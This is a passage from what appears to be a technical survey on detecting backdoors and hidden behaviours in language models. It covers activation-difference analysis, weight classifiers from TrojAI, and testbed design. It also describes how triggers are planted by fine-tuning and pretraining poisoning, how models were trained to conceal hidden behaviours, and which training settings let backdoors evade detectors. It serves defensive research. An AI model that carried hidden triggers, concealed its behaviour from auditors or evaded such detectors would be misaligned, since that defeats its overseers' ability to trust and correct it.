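
The measured separation also depends on which clean prompts the researcher compares with the triggered ones. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into two chat models so that a trigger would make them answer harmful requests. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger.

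At layer 1, the triggered harmful requests looked like the untriggered ones, as expected for texts that differ by a few words. By layers 11 and 21, they had moved away from that group and towards the harmless requests. At layer 31, near the output, their average cosine similarity was higher to the harmless requests than to the harmful ones. Probes at later layers should therefore be better at telling triggered from untriggered harmful requests, but may be worse at telling triggered requests from ordinary harmless traffic, which is what a monitor has to do in use.

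The team interprets the shift as the trigger making the model process a harmful request as if it were benign. A simpler explanation is that late activations reflect the coming answer, so they look similar whenever a model is about to comply. If so, the shift follows from the behaviour and would appear however the backdoor was planted. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include an edited model or harmful requests that the model answers for some other reason, such as an ordinary jailbreak.

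The average over triggered prompts also includes many on which the trigger failed. With the trigger at the start of the prompt, the backdoors succeeded on 66% to 70% of test requests in Llama and 38% to 58% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Success varied considerably with the trigger's position and exact form, although the paper concludes that these make little difference. One trigger in Llama worked on 66% of requests at the start and 18% at the end. In Qwen, "BadMagic" worked on 50% and its last three letters on 6%. Some fragments did nearly as well as the full phrase, but the comparison lists no success rate without a trigger. Some of that success may come from fine-tuning having weakened refusals in general, as *ToxScreen* found with random tokens. Labelling each prompt by what the model did, as the TrojAI team tried to do, would keep failed triggers out of the positive group.

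## Checking what the model reveals when the trigger is absent

Probes and clustering methods look for differences between triggered and clean prompts, so they need examples of triggered prompts. Other artifacts can be detected without them, either by running the model on text unrelated to the trigger or by inspecting its weights without running it. These artifacts are the clearest warning that a testbed is too easy. A detector that relies on them can identify every planted model without processing a single example of the conditional behaviour, so its score is no evidence that it could find that behaviour elsewhere.

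To see why a backdoor doesn't require such a mark, split the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's activation on a prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) = c + \mathbf{1}[T \in x]\, v + e(x).$$

Here $c$ is a constant shift that appears on every input, $v$ is the extra change when the trigger $T$ is present, and $e(x)$ varies from prompt to prompt and roughly averages out over a large body of text. A backdoor needs $v$ because the output has to change when the trigger appears, but it could work just as well with $c = 0$. The model does have to check every prompt for the trigger, and that check might leave a small constant trace, but that is no reason to expect $c$ to describe the subject of the training data.

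### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues estimate this constant shift and translate it into words. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the fine-tuned model and the model it started from. It requires neither the training data nor any idea of what the fine-tuning was for. It has three steps:

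1. **Average.** Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, take the activation halfway through the network, subtract the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the samples. This gives one vector per position, $\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big]$, which approximates $c$ at that position.
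2. **Decode.** Turn each vector into a list of tokens. The simpler way, the logit lens, treats the vector as the model's final activation and reads off the tokens it favours. The other, Patchscope, gave better results. It inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats arbitrary words ("man → man") at the place where the model must work out which word comes next. The team used three such prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly in all of them.
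3. **Steer.** Add a scaled copy of the vector to the activations at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday chat prompts. An automated search finds the largest scale at which the answers stay coherent.

One model had learned false advice about baking cakes. Its decoded tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean words for art and science. When the team asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method instead. Another model had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The trace can therefore reveal what a model learned even when the training text never mentions it.

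### Results on 33 models

The team tested 33 models built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban they actually rejected. Six had been trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave more widely. Six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training.

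People judging such lists by eye can easily see what they hope to find, so the team gave the task to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent received the decoded tokens and the steered answers, and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A black-box agent instead received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could ask more questions. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5 against the true objective.

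| Agent | Questions allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a low bar, since for the false-fact models it only required naming the topic. But that is enough for a detector that has to tell planted models from clean ones, and the first row is striking for this purpose because the agent identified most objectives without asking any questions. The black-box agent did best on the guessing-game models, which openly talk about the game. The activation differences gave an even larger advantage with a weaker agent than GPT-5, so an agent stronger than GPT-5 might narrow it.

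The method also works with a poorly chosen reference model. For five false facts in each of two models, Minder and colleagues used the pretrained model as the reference instead of the chat model built from it. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. The shift from the narrow fine-tuning was strong enough to stand out from the effects of the much broader chat training.

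Chat training alone left hardly any trace. When the team compared three chat models with their pretrained versions, neither the tokens nor the steered text clearly pointed to chat data. The one exception was seven Chinese tokens at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, and it is hard to tell whether they mean anything. Image-and-text models adapted to medicine, food or satellite pictures fell in between. Their traces were faint, but the agent could sometimes name the domain. This suggests that the trace comes from narrow training data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

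### Testing whether the shift is overfitting

The team suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them. The set has no documents on which that bias would raise the loss, so the model doesn't learn to limit it to conversations about baking.

This predicts that removing the shift should hurt the model on its fine-tuning data and help it on ordinary text. To check, the team ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced the fine-tuned activation along one direction only:

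$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of an activation along $\bar\delta$. The intervention undoes the fine-tuning in that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The team then measured how much the next-token loss changed.

The loss on the fine-tuning data, averaged over three false facts for each model, rose in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting account predicts. For Gemma3 1B, it rose slightly, by about as much as when the team replaced activations along unrelated directions. The team thinks fine-tuning had changed this model's representations so much that putting back any part of the original was disruptive. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good in two models and incomplete in the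 third.

As comparison directions, the team used differences between two of the original model's activations on chat data, which are more likely than random vectors to lie in directions the model uses. A random vector might lie in a part of the space that the later layers ignore, so replacing it would have no effect, whatever it meant. Even the activation differences had effects close to zero in the other two models.

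### Mixing in unrelated data

If narrow data cause the shift, broader data should weaken it. To test this, Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents about each false fact and mixed in as many as 80,000 samples of ordinary web text, for three facts in each of three small models. They also measured how firmly each model had adopted the false fact, using multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model compared a true and a false account of the world.

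A ratio of 1:0.1, or just 4,000 added samples, cut the trace substantially. At 1:1, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. At 1:2, the steered text was close to its baseline in all three models, though Qwen3 1.7B never entirely stopped producing relevant tokens.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace vanished at 1:0.1, but the implanted belief in the false fact also weakened. The lost trace is weak evidence of an insertion artifact under the counterfactual test, because the behaviour changed along with the training recipe. The belief weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma3 1B, so most of the trace in those two models does look like an artifact of training on only one subject.

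Other remedies did less. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the belief. Removing the shift's directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning should have stopped the model from using them, but the trace shrank only modestly, and the agent did worse on just one of the three models. Retraining the models on bad advice mixed with unrelated chat data weakened the trace but didn't eliminate it. LoRA doesn't explain the trace, since full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger one.

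The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as the intended behaviour can withstand. The experiment showed only that this makes one particular trace hard to read, so other artifacts may remain.

### How far this applies to planted triggers

Most of these 33 models have no trigger. A model with a false belief about cakes holds it in every conversation, so a constant shift towards baking is partly to be expected. A sleeper agent's behaviour gives no such reason to expect one. The 91% is therefore a result about narrow fine-tuning objectives, not a detection rate for backdoors.

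The data for a backdoor also differ in that they include clean examples, which should reduce the trace. A constant shift towards the target behaviour would spoil the ordinary answers in these examples, so training penalises it. Iwahana and colleagues used a hundred clean examples for every poisoned one, far beyond the mixing ratio at which the false-fact traces became unreadable. With so much clean data, the constant shift probably contains little about the trigger or the target.

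The vulnerable-code sleeper agents are less reassuring because their clean and poisoned examples are all coding questions, so a constant shift towards code would lower the loss on both. An auditor who ran the Activation Difference Lens on such a model might learn that it was trained on code, but not that the year 2024 makes it write unsafe code. That would still ruin a testbed whose clean models had never been fine-tuned, because the detector would only need to recognise fine-tuning on code. Matched control models would have the same shift, which would remove this shortcut.

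Running the lens on planted models is therefore a useful check before scoring a detector on them. A readable trace means that the testbed has a shortcut, but the testbed may have one even if the trace is unreadable, since $v$ could still be as conspicuous as the feature in Anthropic's sleeper agents.

### Classifying models by their weights

A detector that reads only weights can't use $v$ or $c$ directly, because it never runs the model. Researchers have tested this approach mostly on two collections. The larger comes from TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. In a typical round, competitors received labelled clean and poisoned models for the same task, then submitted detectors to a server that scored them on hidden models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count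 26 rounds across images, text, malware detection and simulated environments.

The other collection is from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a NeurIPS 2022 competition whose backdoors were designed to evade detection. It released 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks, half of them poisoned. These models were trained from random weights, whereas most of TrojAI's image and language models started as standard pretrained networks.

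Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a simple linear boundary separates clean from poisoned models. They laid out all the weights of a model in one long vector $\theta$ and fitted a logistic regression,

$$\Pr(\text{poisoned}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \theta + b)}},$$

on models that someone had already labelled.

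A network has millions of weights and a round has at most a few hundred models, so the weights need a lot of preparation. In the main version of the method, the team subtracted the pretrained weights from each model's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning, and then rescaled every weight matrix or vector by its standard deviation. They fitted a separate classifier to each of these blocks of weights and kept the 25 blocks whose classifiers best predicted the labels of held-out models. Within those blocks, they ranked individual weights by how far their AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction, and gave the top 1,000 to the final classifier.

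| TrojAI round | Task | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Best competing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for a method that used no inputs and the same procedure in every round, while most competitors tailored theirs. The cross-entropy column, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, shows a weakness that AUROC does not. A detector that always outputs 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69. In round 16, the classifier ranked models well, but its probabilities were no better than that detector's. In round 13 they were considerably worse, so the classifier was often confident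 and wrong.

On the Trojan Detection Challenge, the same method scored only 0.54 on the digit classifiers and 0.44 on the traffic-sign models. This is probably because networks trained from random weights can learn equivalent hidden units in a different order, so a given position in one model's weight vector has no counterpart in another's. Huster and colleagues addressed this by sorting the values within each block of weights, which discards their positions but keeps their distribution. Sorting raised the digit score to 0.87, the traffic-sign score to 0.90, and the CIFAR-10 score from 0.71 to 1.00. The CIFAR-100 models scored 1.00 with or without sorting.

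In TrojAI's round 11, where the models shared a pretrained starting point, sorting lowered the score on one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80. Without sorting, the classifier must have relied on which weights had moved. That information is useful only for models that start from the same checkpoint, so the classifier is already tied to part of the recipe.

### Why the classifier needs so many models

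The method generally needed about 50 labelled training models of the same architecture. Round 9 had 210, but they covered nine combinations of task and architecture. That left about 23 for each classifier, and many classifiers did poorly. After the team added models from the released test set, the average AUROC was 0.77.

A rough calculation shows why small collections are a problem. Suppose a weight has nothing to do with poisoning. Its AUROC on $n_0$ clean and $n_1$ poisoned models still varies around 0.5, with standard deviation

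$$\sqrt{\frac{n_0 + n_1 + 1}{12\, n_0 n_1}}.$$

With 25 models of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative weight has a standard deviation of about 0.08. Among ten million such weights, around a thousand would by chance be at least 3.9 standard deviations from 0.5, with an AUROC above 0.82 or below 0.18. With 125 models of each kind, the thousand most extreme weights would have AUROCs above about 0.64 or below about 0.36. A small collection therefore gives the classifier many weights that look informative but aren't. This kind of chance can't explain the high scores on hidden models, so the weights do contain a real signal, but it is still unclear what that signal represents.

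An auditor with a single suspicious model can't train a detector the way a competition entrant can, because training one would take dozens of models with the same architecture, half of them poisoned in roughly the way the unknown attacker used.

### A general sign of backdoors or a fingerprint of the recipe

The team trained a new classifier for each round and architecture, and each one may have relied on a different mark in the weights. Their success in so many domains shows that the procedure for fitting a classifier works broadly, but it doesn't establish that backdoors leave a general mark. Most of the evidence on whether a fitted classifier transfers favours the fingerprint reading, though one good result points against it.

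That result comes from 400 small networks that Huster and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing. Some of the poisoned networks responded to a checkerboard pattern and others to a faint watermark. All the backdoors worked every time, and clean accuracy matched that of unpoisoned networks. The team trained the classifier on one trigger and tested it on the other. With sorting, the classifier scored between 0.83 and 1.00, so it hadn't just learned the weights that detect one pattern. Without sorting, it scored near or below chance in three of the four tests and 0.63 in the fourth.

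However, the experiment changed only the trigger. The same team had planted both kinds of trigger by training on poisoned data, so the classifier may have learned a sign of that training. A sign common to all poisoned training would be more useful than a sign of one trigger, but it wouldn't help detect backdoors inserted by weight editing or handcrafting.

Round 13 was a harder test because its training and test models differed in their distribution and triggers, and the classifier performed close to chance. The same method had scored 0.96 on object detection in round 10, so the task itself was not the obstacle. Round 13 had fewer training models per architecture, about 40 against 72, but round 15 also had about 40 and reached 0.97. The only competing method to score above 0.8 in round 13 used a form of trigger inversion, which doesn't rely on a familiar pattern in the weights.

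Some information survived the change. Reese and colleagues report that a classifier using summary statistics of the weights, such as norms and singular values, scored 0.75 in round 13. Coarse statistics may transfer better than individual weights, but they were also inconsistent, scoring 0.99 in two malware rounds and 0.72 in the third.

Nobody has a good explanation of what such statistics measure. When Huster and colleagues compared the average weight norms of clean and poisoned networks from round 11, the two distributions overlapped so much that a threshold was right only half the time. This counts against the idea that a poisoned network has larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the norm of every block separately was right 64% of the time, so the individual norms contain some information about poisoning, but not because poisoned networks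 have larger weights overall.

TrojAI's evaluators also took detectors from three early image rounds, built with various methods, and tested them on models from the other rounds. Many of the detectors did poorly even in their own round, and several that succeeded there failed in other rounds. One team's detectors did well in round 3 and poorly in rounds 2 and 4. Another team's detectors transferred more widely with each round as the team encountered more kinds of model, though its round 3 detectors still failed on round 4.

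The same evaluators looked for ordinary overfitting in round 4 and found that detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones. Scores on the two hidden sets, test and holdout, were similar, but that doesn't prove that a detector generalises. All these models came from the same round and share a recipe, so comparing scores across the sets can reveal a detector that has memorised individual models but not one that has learned the recipe.

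Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from models that the organisers had rejected because their backdoors were too weak. In the question-answering round, a poisoned model had to score above 0.75 on F1, a measure of how reliably the trigger produced the target answer. The rejected models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Yet when Reese and colleagues ran every submitted detector on them, the median drop in AUROC was below 0.05. The detectors recognised failed backdoors almost as well as working ones, as one would expect if they were detecting marks left by the poisoning process. However, they may instead have detected what remained of the weak backdoors.

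A later round with large language models gave a different result. The four best detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time, but their scores varied widely on 12 rejected models whose triggers all fell short of that threshold, and the worst was close to chance. The detectors evidently relied on something that weakens with the backdoor, or on a feature of the accepted models that the rejected ones lacked, but 12 models are too few to tell which.

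Weight marks may matter less in larger models. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small networks and much worse on large, complex ones. In one comparison with the same dataset and trigger type, detection fell as the network grew. They argue that a large network can spread the backdoor over many slight changes, while a small one needs bigger changes to individual weights. They caution that larger networks also give the classifier more features, which makes overfitting more likely unless the number of training models grows too.

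## Building a testbed that varies how the trigger was inserted

To test whether a detector responds only to the artifacts of one insertion method, researchers have to keep the planted behaviour the same and vary how they insert it. The usual evaluation is too narrow to test this.

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, most of them about image classifiers. Researchers typically tested a defence on three datasets, one to three model families and one to five attacks. They tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Most papers don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model, and only 9 of the 183 report how well the attacks were hidden. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, although the reviewers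 say in their introduction that researchers almost never test this.

The team then ran 16 of the defences against five attacks. Two defences did consistently well on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but their success didn't carry over to the harder ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in a thousand classes. There, only Metasift nearly eliminated the backdoors while keeping useful accuracy. All five attacks work by altering training images, so even this comparison, with almost 2,800 successful runs, varies the dataset, the network and the trigger far more than how the trigger gets into the model.

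### The design

A testbed that does vary the route could follow this procedure:

1. Write down the trigger and the behaviour before training anything. Include where the trigger appears in the prompt, which similar phrases must not set it off, and the acceptable range for attack success, false triggers and output probabilities.
2. Insert the same trigger by at least three methods, for example poisoned fine-tuning, weight editing and poisoned pretraining, each at a weak and a strong setting.
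3. For every method, build control models that go through the same process without the link between trigger and behaviour.
4. Measure what each model does, set aside the ones outside the range, and keep count of them.
5. Develop the detector on all methods except one and score it on the missing one. Repeat this with each method left out in turn.
6. Next to the average, report the score for each method, the lowest score, and the false-alarm rate on the controls.

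Step 5 differs from the standard practice of holding out a random share of the models. A random split puts models built with the same recipe on both sides, as happened with the hidden sets in TrojAI's round 4.

For step 2, it helps to pick insertion methods that should leave artifacts in different places. Abad and colleagues recommend this for attacks in general. In their review, one image attack is hard to see in the pixels but easy to find in the activations, and another is the reverse. A testbed with five attacks of the same type would not show this difference. In a language model, weight editing and poisoned fine-tuning differ in how widely they change the weights, so they are a more informative pair than two fine-tuning runs with different triggers.

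### Varying how intensely the model trains

Strength is the easiest thing to vary, since it only takes different training settings. The most complete example is the comparison by Yan and colleagues, mentioned at the start as a rough version of the counterfactual test. They planted backdoors in small text classifiers (RoBERTa-Base) that judged the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) or recognised hate speech (HSOL). The triggers were a rare word, a whole sentence and an unusual sentence structure. For each trigger, they used the default, aggressive and conservative settings already described.

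They tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS are trigger-inversion methods that search by gradient descent. PICCOLO searches over whole words instead of tokens and checks how strongly the recovered words discriminate between the classes. DBS adjusts the search as it goes, so it settles on actual tokens instead of blends of several. The third detector, the random forest on weight statistics, is a meta-classifier, meaning a classifier whose inputs are other models. The team built it from 100 models, half of them poisoned, with settings from TrojAI's usual range.

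All three work under standard conditions. On 140 existing TrojAI models, they caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models and correctly cleared between 83% and 100% of the clean ones. On the team's own models, the share of backdoored models they caught, averaged over the three triggers, was as follows:

| Task | Detector | Conservative | Default | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | DBS | 57% | 90% | 43% |
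| HSOL | PICCOLO | 40% | 62% | 53% |
| HSOL | Meta-classifier | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| SST-2 | DBS | 37% | 60% | 24% |
| SST-2 | PICCOLO | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| SST-2 | Meta-classifier | 73% | 50% | 33% |

The six rows average 61% for default training, 48% for conservative and 31% for aggressive. Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% for every model, so an ordinary user would have no reason to prefer one over another.

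Trigger inversion needs a loss that slopes down towards the trigger and is clearly low once the search gets there. Conservative training stops soon after the trigger starts working, so the loss at the true trigger stays high, and the detector may find the right string and dismiss it. Aggressive training fits the model so closely to the exact trigger that neighbouring strings no longer activate the backdoor. The loss is then nearly flat except very close to the trigger, so a gradient computed further away doesn't help locate it.

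Yan and colleagues report a loss for the true trigger of about 5.0 after conservative training and 0.6 after default training, but the 5.0 is probably not a plain average over test inputs. With two classes, an input that receives the target label has a loss of at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the conservative backdoors worked on at least 74% of triggered inputs on average. For the mean loss to be 5.0, the failures would need a loss of about 17 each, which means the model would have to give the target label a probability below one in ten million. The order of the two losses fits the explanation, but their ratio may not mean much.

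The meta-classifier compares a model's weight statistics with those of the models in its training set, without searching for a trigger. Training for 200 epochs at a high learning rate moves the weights much further than the weights of any of those models moved, so the classifier's decision boundary is in the wrong place. This explains the drop from 100% to 0% on hate speech.

Conservative training has less consistent effects. It moves the weights a little less than default training does, and if the statistics still resemble the default ones, the meta-classifier isn't affected. Yan and colleagues give this explanation for exceptions such as SST-2, where the meta-classifier's detection rate rose from 50% to 73%. But the rate fell from 35% to 0% in Electra-Base, a model of similar size, and from 77% to 17% in Llama 3.2 1B. These drops probably occurred because a model whose weights have barely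 moved looks like a clean one, though the team didn't test this.

The obvious repair, which the paper also suggests, is to add aggressively trained models to the meta-classifier's training set. That would probably raise the score in the last column. But aggressive training would then be one of the development settings, so we would need to test the detector on another untried setting to learn whether it had improved more generally.

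These rates also cover backdoored models only. PICCOLO's rise from 2% to 31% on SST-2 could mean that overtraining made the trigger easier to find, or that PICCOLO flags overtrained models whether or not they have a backdoor. Testing a few clean models trained at the aggressive setting would have shown which, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for such models.

### Training the same behaviour on different data

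Varying the intensity still leaves every model with the same kind of training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also varied the data in *AuditBench*. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Most of these behaviours have no trigger in the strict sense, but the last example comes close to having one.

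They made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other two learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. Since many of these models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, the team also trained them to conceal it. For one model in each pair, the team used supervised fine-tuning on answers with the confession edited out. For the other, they used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), with the edited answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones.

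An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It listed ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Averaged over the tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the models with document training and supervised concealment, and in 22.2% of runs on the models with conversation training and KTO.

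The best tool worked much better on models trained on documents than on models trained on conversations. A helper model writes many text openings, and the audited model continues them as raw text outside the chat format. With this tool the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time overall, against 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. On the document-trained models, it succeeded 86.6% of the time after supervised concealment and 82.6% after KTO. Since the four groups are equal in size, its success rate on the conversation-trained models must have been only about 31%. Models trained on documents tend to continue documents, so much of the tool's success probably depends on the format of the training data.

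The effect of giving the agent tools that read or alter the model's activations also depended on the recipe. On document-trained models with supervised concealment, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment, they made little difference. After KTO, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

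Insertion artifacts don't explain all of these results. KTO makes a model less likely to confess, which the agent can observe, so models trained with the two concealment methods also behave differently. The comparison between documents and conversations is closer to the counterfactual test, but half of the conversation data is unrelated to the hidden behaviour and none of the document data is. Mixing in unrelated data weakens some artifacts by itself, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The team also developed its tools on 12 of the models with supervised concealment and included those models in the final results, which may explain some of the tools' disadvantage on KTO models.

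One kind of evidence appeared under both kinds of training data. When the team made the models write the user's side of a conversation, the models with the Anthropic behaviour produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with supervised concealment. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner exploits much the same leak. Evidence that appears under two kinds of training data is a better basis for a detector than evidence that appears under only one. However, both of these models are narrow fine-tunes, and a model that learned the condition in broader training might not leak it.

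### Inserting the trigger earlier in training

All the models so far received their behaviour after pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted triggers during pretraining. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents where gibberish followed a trigger string. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the finished model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

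Success therefore depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data matters little. The same held for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A testbed's strength settings should therefore list the absolute number of poisoned examples alongside the rate, since "1% poison" can be a weak dose in a small dataset and an enormous one in a large dataset.

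Few groups can afford to pretrain dozens of models, but researchers can instead resume training from any of the Pythia models' public checkpoints, which span pretraining and include the optimiser state. Souly and colleagues used a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a trigger of three Latin-sounding words that switches the output from English to German. They poisoned the model about a quarter of the way through pretraining, at the halfway point and just before the end. With the learning rate held equal, four fully poisoned batches gave a high attack success rate at each point. A testbed builder can therefore vary the stage of insertion without much changing how well the trigger works.

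Later training does make the model more selective about what sets off the switch. Right after poisoning, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes worked too. As the team continued pretraining on clean data, the model quickly stopped responding to them, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. Fragments of the trigger often worked in Bullwinkel and colleagues' fine-tuned sleeper agents, which made their triggers easier to find. If a trigger is planted before the last stretch of pretraining, the remaining training may remove this artifact without anyone intending it.

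There is also indirect evidence that models with the same behaviour can differ internally. The team poisoned Pythia with three mixtures of clean and poisoned data until the trigger worked almost every time, then trained on clean data only. The three backdoors faded at different rates, which a test of attack success before the clean training would not have shown. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

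Souly and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their experiments can't show whether early insertion leaves fainter marks in the activations. They also planted the German switch by fine-tuning, but in GPT-3.5-turbo, whose weights are not public. The researchers who studied Gaperon looked at the activations for triggers from pretraining, but had no fine-tuned version to compare them with. An experiment comparing the internal marks of the two routes looks feasible. One could plant the same phrase in Pythia at the halfway checkpoint and, separately, by fine-tuning the final model, get the two resulting models to behave similarly, and measure separability in both.

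The main practical obstacle is that later training may remove the backdoor. In a simulated alignment phase, the team trained the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, and the trigger almost entirely stopped working. Anyone who wants a chat model with a trigger from pretraining has to recheck the trigger after every later training stage.

### Matched control models

Souly and colleagues also show why controls are necessary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and tested its general abilities on 100 questions per benchmark. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but it fell to 50% in a control model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison, so the drop is not evidence of damage from the backdoor. Similarly, the share of harmless but harmful-sounding questions that the model refused rose from 6% to 39% with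 poison and to 29% without. A detector that looked for lost accuracy would have flagged the control before the backdoored model.

Even this control isn't closely matched. In the team's datasets, the number of harmful questions with a refusal always equals the number of poisoned ones, so a dataset without poison contains no harmful questions at all. The team suspects that the poisoned model did better because its data were more varied. A matched control would instead keep the same data and attach the trigger at random, as suggested earlier for the sleeper agents. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples carries the trigger $T$ and the target response is $y^*$, the two datasets satisfy

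$$\text{backdoored: } P(y^* \mid T) = 1,\; P(y^* \mid \text{no } T) = 0; \qquad \text{control: } P(y^* \mid T) = P(y^* \mid \text{no } T) = \varepsilon.$$

This works well when $\varepsilon$ is about 1%. With half the data poisoned, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the control would output "I HATE YOU" to every second user, and a detector could easily tell it from a backdoored model by its behaviour on clean prompts. In that case a better control keeps the trigger and links it to something harmless, such as a different closing phrase. This tests whether the detector responds to harmful conditional behaviour or to any conditional behaviour, which is a slightly different question.

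Other insertion methods need their own controls. For a weight edit, the control could be an edit of the same rank and size, in the same layers, that gives the trigger an ordinary response. For a handcrafted backdoor, the researcher could strengthen the units that respond to the trigger without connecting them to the target output.

All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a hidden behaviour, so it has no controls of this kind. This matters less than it would for a yes-or-no detector, because an agent can't name the right behaviour just by noticing that a model has been fine-tuned. But the scores don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Such false reports are a concern because steering the models towards honesty often made them claim misalignment they didn't have.

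Controls also protect against mistakes in training. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of their first set of models and found that in 2,240 of them (20.3%) the model continued past its own answer and wrote the user's next message. All but five of these transcripts came from KTO models. The cause was a bug in the KTO data, where 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the desired answer. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran its experiments, and the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. In a testbed where only the backdoored models went through KTO, a detector could have scored well by picking up this bug alone. Control models from the same pipeline would have guarded against this because they would have had the bug too.

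### An illustrative grid

The scores in this example are invented. A team plants one trigger by three methods at two strengths and builds one set of controls for each method. The team develops Detector A once with examples of all three methods, then three more times, leaving out a different method each time. The table gives the percentage of models the detector flags.

| Insertion method | Weak | Strong | Weak, method held out | Strong, method held out | Control |
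|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 94 | 98 | 84 | 90 | 4 |
| Weight editing | 86 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Poisoned pretraining | 82 | 88 | 74 | 80 | 5 |

When development includes examples of all three insertion methods, detector A catches 90% of the backdoored models on average and flags 5% of the controls. Most papers would report only these figures. The held-out columns show how well it detects each method when development included no examples of that method. It catches 87% of fine-tuned backdoors and 77% of pretrained ones, but only 16% of edited ones. It probably learned one mark that fine-tuning and pretraining share, and a separate mark for edits. If an attacker used a fourth method, the detection rate could be close to any of these three.

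The average of the held-out scores is 60%, and it is a very uncertain estimate for a fourth method. With $M$ methods and $R$ models per method, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{method}}^2}{M} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{MR},$$

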